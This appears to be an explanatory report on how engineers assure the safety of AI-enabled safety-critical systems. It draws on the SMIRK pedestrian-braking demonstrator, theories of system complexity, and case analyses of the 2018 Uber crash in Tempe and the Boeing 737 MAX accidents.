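# Sources of complexity in safety-critical systems that use AI, and the safety problems each creates

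## How is the safety of a critical system normally shown?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, car brakes, radiotherapy machines and the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor. Engineers traditionally wrote the software in such systems as explicit rules. Many newer systems contain at least one learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data. An AI-enabled system includes the learned component and the ordinary hardware, software and people around it.

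AI tends to make safety-critical systems more complex, meaning that engineers find it harder to predict the behaviour of the whole from its parts. This complexity has three sources: components that interact tightly, machines that take on wider tasks, and development that moves fast and reaches many users at once. Each source weakens some step in the process engineers use to show that a system is safe. That process has an impressive record. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) equates this to one person flying every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

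### The example: a car that brakes for pedestrians

Automatic emergency braking is a simple enough example to follow from start to finish. The car applies its own brakes when a collision is imminent. In the United States, the federal standard FMVSS 127 requires this function on all new light vehicles, for pedestrians as well as vehicles ahead (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, Federal Register, 2024). The brakes must act at any forward speed above 6.2 mph (*NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking*, AftermarketNews). Carmakers have until September 2029 to comply, but *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes litigation and a government freeze that leave both the date and the final form of the rule in doubt.

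Carmakers rarely publish the safety argument for a braking system. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives the complete argument for SMIRK, a demonstrator built by a group of Swedish companies and research institutes. A radar tracks objects ahead, and software computes the time to collision, assuming that the car and object keep their present course and speed. If that time is below four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network trained to find pedestrians. If the network finds one, a second learned model checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules reject physically impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes at full force. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its makers warn against ever putting it in a real vehicle.

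### From hazard to service

The conventional process starts from what could go wrong with the vehicle as a whole. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some surrounding conditions. Unwanted braking is a hazard because braking hard may kill someone when a lorry is close behind, even though it hurts nobody on an empty road. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards in a workshop with all the partner organisations. The system could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake when it should not, which they call ghost braking.

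Safety engineers distinguish hazards from failures, faults and errors. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines a failure as a departure from specified or expected behaviour, a fault as its cause, and an error as the incorrect internal state in between. In SMIRK, a gap in the training images would be a fault, a wrong "no pedestrian" value in the computer would be an error, and the missing brake signal would be a failure.

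The next step is to assess risk, which combines the severity of a harm with its frequency. Bloomfield and Rushby treat risk as the product of the two, so for a harm of a given severity, limiting the risk means bounding the frequency. The National Academies count a system as safe when its risk is below a tolerable level, and they stress that this level is a social judgement. The same aircraft, for example, may face one threshold in commercial use and another in military use. The SMIRK team rated each hazard by severity and by controllability, which is the chance that the driver can still prevent the harm. They rated missing a pedestrian as more severe than ghost braking but highly controllable, because the driver can brake. Ghost braking was still potentially fatal, and almost impossible for the driver to counteract, so the team had to design against both hazards.

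Engineers then choose safeguards in an accepted order of preference. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes this order for machinery. Engineers remove the hazard by design if possible, add a protective mechanism if not, and use warnings and instructions only for the risk that remains. An automatic brake is a protective mechanism, and such mechanisms introduce failures of their own, such as ghost braking.

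The safeguards lead to safety requirements. SMIRK's top-level requirement is that the car shall start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. To ensure the car brakes when it should, the system must identify pedestrians whenever the time to collision drops below four seconds. To avoid needless braking, it must also reject false detections in images unlike the training data. More detailed requirements set numerical limits. For example, the detector may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and raise no more than one false alarm per thousand images within 80 metres. The team adapted several of these limits from earlier research on pedestrian detection.

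Engineers then design and build the system, and check it in two ways that are easy to confuse. Verification checks that the system meets its specification. Validation checks that the system, as specified, is safe and fit for its purpose in real use. For SMIRK, verification includes measuring whether it misses fewer than 7% of nearby pedestrians, while validation includes asking whether that limit is good enough for a country road. SMIRK's requirements cover only upright pedestrians, so the system could pass every verification test and still fail to brake for someone lying on the road. Engineers often draw the whole sequence as a V, with requirements and design descending on the left, construction at the bottom, and verification and validation rising on the right. They put so much effort into requirements and design because errors found late cost far more to fix.

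The manufacturer continues the process after the product is on the market by monitoring the system for anomalies and degradation, maintaining it, and documenting every change. For a braking function, this would include collecting drivers' reports of ghost braking and tracing each one to a cause.

All of this work goes into an assurance case, which Adler and Klaes, following ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, define as a reasoned, auditable document that supports a top-level claim with systematic argument, evidence and explicit assumptions. When the claim is about safety, engineers call the document a safety case, and safety assurance is the whole effort of justifying confidence that a system is acceptably safe. SMIRK's safety case covers its learned pedestrian recognition and draws on 34 items, from the hazard ratings to the test logs. The assumptions matter as much as the evidence. If all of SMIRK's tests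 took place in simulated daylight, the argument should state daylight as a condition so that an auditor can find it and object to it.

### Integrity levels and the standards behind them

The amount of evidence needed depends on the risk. Functional safety standards link the two through safety integrity levels (SILs), which typically run from SIL 1 for the least critical functions to SIL 4 for the most critical. As Adler and Klaes explain, an engineer rates the risk that a given malfunction would pose, looks up the corresponding level, and then consults tables of the measures that level requires at each step of development. Different combinations of measures can satisfy the same level. The National Academies suggest that traffic lights could need SIL 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls SIL 4. A higher level typically means more redundancy, more rigorous testing and tighter limits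 on design and operation.

Each level also has a target probability of failure. For a SIL 4 safety function, for example, the target is at most about one failure in every 10,000 to 100,000 situations where it is needed. These targets apply only to random hardware faults, such as a part wearing out. The standards treat every software fault as systematic, meaning it comes from a mistake in development. For systematic faults, they prescribe working methods instead of numerical targets.

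Three standards set out most of this. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems in many industries, ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles, and DO-178C governs aircraft software. All three require more rigour where the risk is higher, but they measure criticality differently. IEC 61508 uses the amount of risk reduction the function must provide, DO-178C puts more weight on severity, and ISO 26262 includes controllability, which is also one of the two ratings in SMIRK's hazard analysis. A newer automotive standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned but the function is not good enough for the situation. A typical case is a camera system that cannot pick out a pedestrian against a low sun.

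### The 4+1 principles

The standards differ in their terminology, concepts and recommendations, so it is hard to say in general how a new technology affects them. In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly argue that the same four principles underlie them all, along with a fifth that governs how thoroughly engineers must establish the other four.

Principle 1 is that software safety requirements must address the ways software can contribute to hazards, which means they have to name specific failures. For example, some infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein, registered a single keystroke as several, so a rate of 10 millilitres an hour could become 100. A general requirement that the software be correct would not have directed anyone to that failure. SMIRK's separate requirements for missed pedestrians and for ghost braking follow this principle.

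Principle 2 is that engineers must preserve the intent of those requirements as they break them down into detail. In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Under a sound high-level requirement, the spoilers and thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft, could deploy only on the ground. The detailed software requirements defined "on the ground" as more than 12 tons of weight on each main landing gear or, for the spoilers alone, wheels turning faster than 72 knots. The pilots had banked the aircraft against an expected crosswind, so it touched down on one side, and the wheel on that side slid on the water without spinning up. The software worked as specified and blocked both means of braking. The aircraft hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died.

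Principle 3, the most familiar, is that the software must satisfy its safety requirements and engineers must have evidence that it does. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because a software error shut down the descent engines too early. The tests had not adequately covered the brief false touchdown signals that could trigger this. In the braking example, the evidence for Principle 3 is the measured rate of misses and false alarms.

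Software can meet every requirement and still do something dangerous that no requirement mentions, because of a side effect of the design or a programming error. Principle 4 therefore requires engineers to identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software. The navigation unit on a Boeing 777 that left Perth in 2005 had excluded a failed accelerometer years earlier, but after a restart its software no longer treated that sensor as faulty. When the backup failed too, the unit went back to using the broken sensor, and the crew had to disengage the autopilot and override automatic commands to return safely. One of SMIRK's design choices needs the same kind of scrutiny. Once its software has rejected an object as unlike the training data, it keeps rejecting that object whatever later images contain. The rule helps prevent ghost braking, but the software would also keep rejecting a real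 pedestrian after one wrong rejection.

The last principle, 4+1, is that engineers must establish confidence in the software in proportion to its contribution to risk. If the Boeing 777's primary flight computer fails, nothing else can control the aircraft, so it needed the highest level of assurance, including triple redundancy and mathematical proofs. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, an independent hard-wired system backs up the computerised reactor protection, so the software needs less evidence. A driver provides a similar backup when SMIRK misses a pedestrian, but not when it ghost brakes.

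Hawkins and colleagues find that existing standards handle Principle 3 best. For Principle 2, the standards require engineers to trace each requirement to its source, but are weaker on recording why the detailed version preserves the original intent. Hazard analysis of the software itself, which is part of Principle 4, gets the least discussion.

### How engineers make a learned component

In ordinary software, an engineer can trace a requirement to the code that implements it. SMIRK's pedestrian detector is a neural network with 191 layers and about 7.5 million numerical parameters. No lines of code define a pedestrian, and the detector's behaviour depends on the parameter values set during training. According to the National Academies, the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples. That specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible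 image, so engineers have to assume that the component will respond sensibly to inputs between the examples.

Engineers can specify the data, but they first need to know where the system will work. An operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to operate. *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Czarnecki, lists the usual conditions for a car: time of day, type of road, geographic area, traffic and weather. SMIRK's domain is deliberately narrow. It is limited to single-lane rural asphalt with clear markings, in clear daytime weather, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. The safety case covers only those conditions. The team also used the domain to write requirements for the data, which had to include every type of pedestrian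 in the domain, every angle of view, distances from 10 to 100 metres, and partly hidden figures. They then traced each data requirement back to the safety requirements it supports.

To produce the images, the team scripted 4,928 simulated scenes with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones and pyramids. The simulator supplied the correct answer for each image, a box around the pedestrian. Training on such labelled examples is known as supervised learning. An algorithm runs the images through the network, computes a score for how far the outputs fall from the correct answers (the "loss"), and adjusts the parameters to reduce it, over and over. Low loss on the training images does not guarantee low loss on new ones, so engineers always hold some data back. Borg and colleagues kept three separate sets: one for development, one for the developers' own tests, and one for independent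 verification by engineers who had no part in building the model. They divided the sets by human figure, so that the only child in the simulator's catalogue appeared in the verification set and nowhere else. (Machine-learning practitioners also speak of a "validation set", by which they mean data for tuning a model. It has nothing to do with validation in the safety engineer's sense.)

On the 208,884 verification images, the detector alone failed one of its requirements. It produced false alarms within 80 metres in 0.21% of images, above the limit of 0.1%. These included badly fitted boxes around real pedestrians. Adding the model that rejects unfamiliar images cut the false-alarm rate to 0.015%, but raised the share of pedestrians missed within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%, still within the 7% limit. Whether that trade is good depends on how much a false alarm matters relative to a missed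 pedestrian, which accuracy figures don't measure.

Finally, the team tested the complete braking system in simulated driving. They chose 25 of the 2,430 possible combinations of pedestrian, speed, distance and angle, so that every pair of conditions appeared in at least one scenario. SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which left about a second to stop. The car hit the pedestrian at almost full speed, even though the detector had done everything its specification required.

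## What makes a system complex, and how does AI add to it?

No part of SMIRK had broken when it hit the running pedestrian in simulation, but an engineer could have predicted the collision from two speeds and a starting distance. This kind of calculation stops working in a complex system. *Safety, Complexity, and Automated Driving* (Burton, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) uses a definition from complexity science, in which a system is complex if some of its behaviours arise from interactions between its parts and nobody would predict them from knowledge of the parts and their interactions alone. Such behaviours are emergent, meaning they belong to the whole system and to no single part.

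A system's complexity has little to do with its size. A car's automatic gearbox has hundreds of parts, but an engineer who knows how many teeth each gear has can calculate how fast the output shaft will turn. The gearbox is complicated but not complex. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) classifies most traditional engineered systems as complicated, because their behaviour can be predicted with enough expertise and computing power.

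*Safer Complex Systems* (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021) gives Conway's Game of Life as an example of a small system that is complex. The game is a grid of squares, each alive or dead. On every turn, a living square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead square comes alive if exactly three are. Neither rule includes movement, but together they produce shapes such as the "glider", a group of five living squares that moves diagonally across an empty grid forever.

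The glider also shows that the definition is a little too strong, since a computer can apply the rules and predict every step. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies safety science to AI, more carefully defines an emergent property as one with a short description at the level of the whole and a needlessly complicated one at the level of the parts. A glider is easy to describe as a moving shape but tedious to describe square by square. Safety is emergent in the same sense, because "the car does not hit people" is a simple statement about a car in traffic but hard to restate as a property of the camera. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, suggests defining complexity as "intellectual unmanageability", which makes it depend on the engineers as well as the machine. Under any of these definitions, engineers often have to run or simulate the system to learn what it will do.

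AI adds complexity inside a single component. A camera image is a grid of pixel values, and *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) treats "pedestrian" as an emergent phenomenon of those values. McDermid and colleagues expect even small machine-learning systems to be complex, especially if they keep learning in operation.

### Traffic as an example

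Complex systems tend to share several features, which Burton and colleagues illustrate with road traffic. One is a semi-permeable boundary: where the system ends depends on the purpose of the analysis. An engineer checking how an automated car drives may treat its sensors, computers and actuators as the system. A city planning a robotaxi service would also include other road users, the emergency services, the roads and the effect on public transport. A hazard analysis can easily miss whatever lies outside the chosen boundary.

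Complex systems also respond non-linearly, so the same input can have very different effects depending on the state of the system. A driver who taps the brakes on a quiet motorway delays nobody, but in dense traffic each driver behind brakes slightly harder than the one in front, until cars further back stop. The traffic has passed a tipping point, a rapid change from one state to another, without any crash or roadworks. One episode of ghost braking could have the same effect. SMIRK's tests could not have revealed this, because they included no other traffic.

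Finally, complex systems can organise themselves. Drivers at a crowded junction clear a path for an ambulance without anyone directing them. People also adapt to automated vehicles. If pedestrians learn that cars always brake for them, they may start stepping into the road sooner. That would change how often the hazard the braking system was designed for arises, and the original risk assessment would be out of date.

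### Perrow's two dimensions

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed an influential account of complexity after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes its two dimensions. Interactive complexity is the potential for components to interact in unplanned ways, producing sequences of events that operators cannot see or immediately understand. Tight coupling means that the parts depend on each other so closely that a change in one rapidly affects the others.

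*The Missing Variable* (2025) gives an example of interactive complexity involving an AI tool that supports human decisions. A minor sensor glitch affects the AI's output, and the operator already has slight doubts about the tool. Neither problem would matter much alone, but together they lead the operator to ignore a critical warning.

Automatic emergency braking is tightly coupled because a false detection can cause a hard stop before the driver can react. An AI tool that marks suspicious X-rays for a radiologist to read the next morning is much more loosely coupled, even if it uses a similar neural network. The patient-safety site PSNet, in its 2019 summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, stresses that each step in a tightly coupled process must finish within a certain period once the process has begun.

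Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Dulac and colleagues dispute this, but they accept that both properties raise the risk, and they note that tight coupling itself leads to interactive complexity. Designers have some control over coupling. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors with carefully limited handovers, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. This spacing limits how many aircraft the system can handle. Designers often choose tight coupling because it makes a system more efficient or lets it do more.

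### Leveson's four kinds of complexity

Leveson, an engineer, divides complexity into finer categories. One of them, interactive complexity, concerns interactions among components and is close to Perrow's concept. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004), she explains that software increases interactive complexity by letting engineers connect many more components in feedback loops, so a disturbance in one place can spread widely. In an AI-enabled car, a slightly misplaced box around a pedestrian could cause errors in the software that predicts the pedestrian's path, and then in the software that plans the car's route.

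Dynamic complexity comes from change over time. Retraining a pedestrian detector to recognise scooters might unintentionally change how it handles wheelchairs. The behaviour of people around the system changes too, for example when drivers check the road less often after months without an alarm.

Decompositional complexity arises when a system's parts don't correspond to its functions. In conventional braking software, one module might calculate the time to collision and another might apply the brakes, so an engineer knows where to look when either function goes wrong. SMIRK's pedestrian detector has no layer dedicated to recognising children or people half hidden behind a parked car, so if it misses children, engineers have no specific part to inspect or repair.

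In non-linear complexity, cause and effect have no direct or obvious relation. McDermid and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a network rates part of a video frame as 83% likely to be a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks identical to a human, it rates the same object as 26% likely to be a pedestrian and 67% likely to be a road sign. A braking system that acts only above a 50% threshold would respond to the pedestrian in the first frame but not in the second.

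These kinds of complexity overlap, and Leveson defines each only briefly and gives no way to measure it. Distinguishing them is still useful because they call for different precautions. For example, more space between cars reduces coupling but does not make a neural network easier to inspect.

### The Safer Complex Systems framework

McDermid and colleagues wanted to trace how the system properties that Perrow and Leveson describe lead to harm, and who could intervene. Their framework, written for a programme of the Royal Academy of Engineering and Lloyd's Register Foundation, runs from causes of complexity through their consequences to systemic failures. Controls applied during design or operation can interrupt this sequence, and exacerbating factors make it worse. The sequence resembles the conventional chain from fault to error to failure, but it need not start with a faulty part.

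A systemic failure comes from interactions between parts, or between the system and its surroundings. McDermid and colleagues count the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as systemic because the unsafe behaviour emerged from the aircraft and its pilots together. The pilots had extreme difficulty overriding an automatic flight-control function called MCAS. If a badly made brake seizes and a tyre bursts on landing, McDermid and colleagues do not count the failure as systemic, because one defective part explains it.

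The framework has three layers. The governance layer consists of laws, standards and regulators. The management layer covers the organisations that design, operate and maintain the system. The technical layer includes the machine, its safety analysis and the people who use it or come near it, willingly or not. The table gives one example for each element at each layer.

| | Governance | Management | Technical |
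|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of complexity | Different rules in different jurisdictions | Old software in a new configuration | Unpredictable surroundings |
| Consequences | Standards that lag behind technology | Unnoticed transfer of risk to other people | Unexpected behaviour in unusual conditions |
| Systemic failures | Inadequate regulatory control | Lack of accountability for a risk | Operators unable to override the machine |
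| Exacerbating factors | No international coordinating body | Casual labour, which weakens safety culture | Supposedly independent events that turn out to be linked |
| Design-time controls | Voluntary guidelines, which can change faster than law | Agile development | Independent assessment |
| Operation-time controls | Checks on similar systems after an incident | Analysis of operating data for early warnings | Rehearsals for emergencies |

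Burton and colleagues applied the framework to automated lane keeping, which Britain was then considering for its motorways. On smart motorways, a red X above a lane means that drivers must leave it. The proposed lane-keeping regulations did not mention these signs or require cars to be able to change lanes. A car could therefore comply with the lane-keeping regulations and still keep driving in a closed lane. The cause was in the governance layer, where the interaction between these regulations and the motorway rules also left liability unclear. There was also a technical problem, because cars from different manufacturers might behave differently at a red X, and human drivers might react unpredictably to an automated car that drove past one.

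Burton and colleagues suggest revising the lane-keeping specification to cover the signs and making different manufacturers' cars behave consistently. They also suggest having the road infrastructure coordinate the cars, for example by moving them all in the same direction out of a closed lane. This coordination would require more communication between vehicles and infrastructure, which would create new interactions and could let one security weakness affect many cars at once.

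Leveson's 2004 paper describes a safeguard that added complexity. A NASA experimental aircraft carried two versions of its control software so that one could cover for errors in the other. Every software problem that engineers found in flight testing came from the system that managed the two versions, while the control software worked perfectly.

The framework is most useful as a list of places to look for safety problems. McDermid and colleagues developed it partly from past accidents, including the 737 MAX crashes, so its fit with those accidents is weak evidence that it would have helped anyone foresee them. They present it as a first version and say analysts would need more explicit links between its elements to use it for more than description.

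### Interaction, capability, and rapid development at scale

Of the three sources of complexity AI brings, interaction fits the older accounts best. It covers both of Perrow's dimensions and Leveson's interactive complexity, and it often produces non-linear effects. In the Safer Complex Systems framework, it corresponds to causes such as interconnected systems, mixtures of different components, and contact between people and machines. It mainly weakens Principle 1 of the 4+1 principles, which says that safety requirements must address the ways software can contribute to hazards. This principle is harder to meet because engineers cannot write a requirement against a combination of events they have not imagined.

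Capability, meaning the wider range of tasks that machines take on, fits less obviously into Perrow's account, although a machine that handles more situations has more opportunities for unplanned interactions. It connects more directly to Leveson's decompositional complexity, because engineers often use large neural networks for tasks too varied to program by hand. In the framework, it appears mainly as complex surroundings and open system boundaries. It mainly affects Principle 2, which requires engineers to preserve the intent of safety requirements as they work out the details. "Brake for pedestrians" is already hard to turn into detailed requirements, and "drive considerately through a city" is much harder. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) use "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend and what they have specified. They attribute it to unpredictable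 surroundings, unpredictable systems, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines.

Rapid development at scale overlaps with Leveson's dynamic complexity but has no direct counterpart in Perrow's two dimensions. Leveson also treats the pace of technology as a separate pressure on safety. She writes that a basic discovery took an average of 30 years to become a commercial product early in the twentieth century. By the time of her 2004 paper it took two or three years, which left much less time to test designs and learn from experience. The framework lists rapid technological change as a cause of complexity and slow-moving standards as a consequence. Rapid development at scale mainly makes Principle 4+1, which requires confidence in proportion to risk, harder to meet. Any update can make existing evidence less relevant, and a single shared fault could do more harm as the number of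 users grows.

The three sources overlap. Scale alone doesn't make a system complex under the definition above. A million identical cars on separate test tracks would be no more complex than one car, although a shared fault would threaten far more people. If those cars shared the same roads, they would interact, so scale would become partly a matter of interaction. An update that enables lane-keeping cars to change lanes would involve all three sources.

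Experts can also classify the same accident differently. Hawkins and colleagues treat the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as a case of inadequate testing, but Leveson describes it as an accident caused by interactions between components. The landing legs produced false touchdown signals as they unfolded, which was normal, and the software responded as its specification required. Both descriptions are reasonable, because better tests might have caught the problem, but more reliable legs or software would not have prevented it.

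### From complexity to assurance uncertainty

Complexity makes it harder to predict how a system will behave, and therefore harder to know whether the argument for its safety is sound. Burton and Herd use the term "assurance uncertainty" for a lack of knowledge, and so of confidence, about whether an assurance argument is complete and valid. This uncertainty may concern the evidence, the reasoning, the overall claim, or whether the argument will remain valid over time.

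They trace it to uncertainty in three places. In the braking example, the environment is uncertain because a pedestrian may turn back halfway across the road. Observations are uncertain because the camera has limited resolution and may face into the sun. The technical system is uncertain because the neural network may misinterpret even a clear image. The car's response then affects what other people do, which changes the scene it must interpret next. Engineers judge all this from a limited set of tests, so they also can't be sure how much uncertainty remains.

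Statistics can deal with some of it. Suppose that 100,000 of SMIRK's verification images showed a pedestrian within 50 metres, and that each was an independent trial. The measured miss rate of 3.2% would then have a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × √(0.032 × 0.968 / 100,000), or 0.1 percentage points. Even with that margin, the miss rate would be well below the 7% limit. But many images came from the same simulated scenes, so they were not independent and the true margin is wider.

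A larger set of similar images would narrow the margin, but engineers still would not know whether they were the right images. All of them came from one simulator, whose catalogue contained a single child. Drawing on Dow's hierarchy of uncertainty, Burton and Herd distinguish this doubt about whether the evidence is complete from ordinary statistical error. They describe a level above both, where engineers cannot assume that they understand how the system and its surroundings work. Reliable numbers are no longer possible at that level, so engineers have to rely largely on qualitative judgement.

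Existing standards only partly address this. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. It requires manufacturers to look for "triggering conditions", which are situations that expose a weakness in the system, and to argue that the ones they have not found are unlikely to cause harm. Burton and McDermid point out that the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for this remaining risk, and they expect that complex systems will always have some undiscovered triggering conditions.

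## How can components that work as designed cause an accident together?

Systemic failures can happen without a faulty part, but Bloomfield and Rushby add that the components may be meeting faulty requirements, and that a fault in one component can set off the wider failure. Both qualifications apply to the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had access to the car's data, so its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows what the software computed at each moment before the impact.

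### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road. An experimental automated driving system, fitted by Uber, had been driving the car for about 19 minutes on a test route. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. A brick path on the median looked like a walkway, although signs there prohibited pedestrians from crossing. Investigators found no mechanical defect in the car, and the driving system recorded no sensor or system failure during the trip.

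Uber's software detected objects with lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar and cameras, and classified each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted where the object would go, using a goal typical of its class and its tracking history, the record of where it had already been. For example, the software normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. If an object's predicted path crossed the car's, the software changed the car's speed or direction.

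Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using that object's tracking history. It also assigned no goal to objects classified as "other" and treated them as stationary. The table shows how these two rules affected the software's predictions as the woman crossed from left to right in front of the car.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
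| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

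The software never predicted that she would cross the road. Uber's software discarded an object's past positions each time it changed the object's label, a plausible rule because a new label may mean that the sensors have picked up a different object. The rule would have done little harm if the labels had been stable, and the wrong labels would have mattered less if the software had kept the history, because her successive positions showed something moving sideways across the lanes. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), a comparison of designs for driving systems, describes tracking as essential to prediction because past positions reveal an object's speed and place in the lane.

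A correct label might not have been enough either, because the software did not assign the goal of crossing the street to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around the right side of what it treated as a stationary object. The woman was walking in that direction, and 0.3 seconds later the plan was no longer possible.

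### Why the car did not brake

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required the car to decelerate at more than 7 m/s², or to increase its deceleration by more than 5 m/s² per second. When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber added this delay because it was worried about false alarms, the same problem as SMIRK's ghost braking. The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard and look for another path. It also gave the human operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

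After the delay, the software would brake hard only if braking within its limits could still avoid the collision completely. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. The alert in Tempe came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The earlier failure to predict the woman's path probably mattered more than the one-second delay. When the delay began, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Under Uber's limits, building up to a deceleration of 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that immediate braking within those limits would still have led to an impact at 30 to 35 mph, unless slowing the car gave the woman time to get clear. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the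 car was 74 metres away and could have stopped with a deceleration of about 3 m/s², which would not have counted as an emergency.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Switching off Volvo's system avoided these problems, but it also removed a safeguard that did not depend on Uber's classifications.

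Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking slowed the car enough for her to walk clear in 17 of them, and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates the system's performance. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

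The last safeguard was the operator, whose job was to watch the road and take control in an emergency. A television show was streaming on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including most of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash. It named her failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. Her inattention was especially dangerous because the braking design relied on her in exactly the situations the software could not handle.

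### The company and the state

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One monitored the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, and gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. The remaining operator no longer had a colleague who could help spot hazards and might have objected to the operator using a phone. The operator also sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

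Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings. In the checks it did make between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, so it had reason to expect that operators would be distracted. It had no safety division or dedicated safety manager, and the head of operations, who had no background in safety management, was also responsible for safety.

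The company also knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and operator training covered jaywalking. Yet the prediction software had no goal for such a crossing, so its designers and the people who trained operators were working from different assumptions.

Arizona required no safety plan or application from companies that tested automated cars with a person inside. An executive order issued 17 days before the crash set some conditions for cars without anyone on board, but it added no specific safety requirements for cars with an operator. Both the state's rules and Uber's software therefore relied on the operator. The federal government had no safety standards for automated driving systems, and it let companies choose whether to submit a safety assessment. It also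 did not yet require emergency braking, so switching off Volvo's system broke no federal standard.

Burton and colleagues use their framework to argue that the software's shortcomings and the operator's behaviour arose partly from these management and governance decisions. They point to market pressure, poor understanding of the risks, and a state that was trying to attract business while regulating it. The analysis explains why so many safeguards were missing at once, but it was made with hindsight and doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the full sequence.

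Many of the individual problems were fixable, though. By December 2018, Uber had changed its software to keep an object's history after reclassification, to account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and to brake without the one-second delay. It had also changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo on which braking command should take priority, so that Uber's system and Volvo's could run together. In Uber's simulation of the crash, newer software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. That software also classified the woman correctly, so the simulation does not show how much keeping the history would have helped on its own.

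### What the Boeing 737 MAX has in common with Tempe

Dangerous interactions can also occur without AI, as the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes show. The flight-control function MCAS followed conventional programmed rules, pushing the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. In both crashes the sensor reading was wrong, and MCAS responded to it as designed. The pilots then had to counteract repeated commands from a function they knew little about. As at Tempe, the response of the rest of the system made a component error much more dangerous.

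The organisational causes also look familiar. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around MCAS. Boeing argued to regulators that the function's successful use in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety, but this did not establish that the 737 MAX version was safe, because that version had important differences. Boeing did not tell pilots about these differences.

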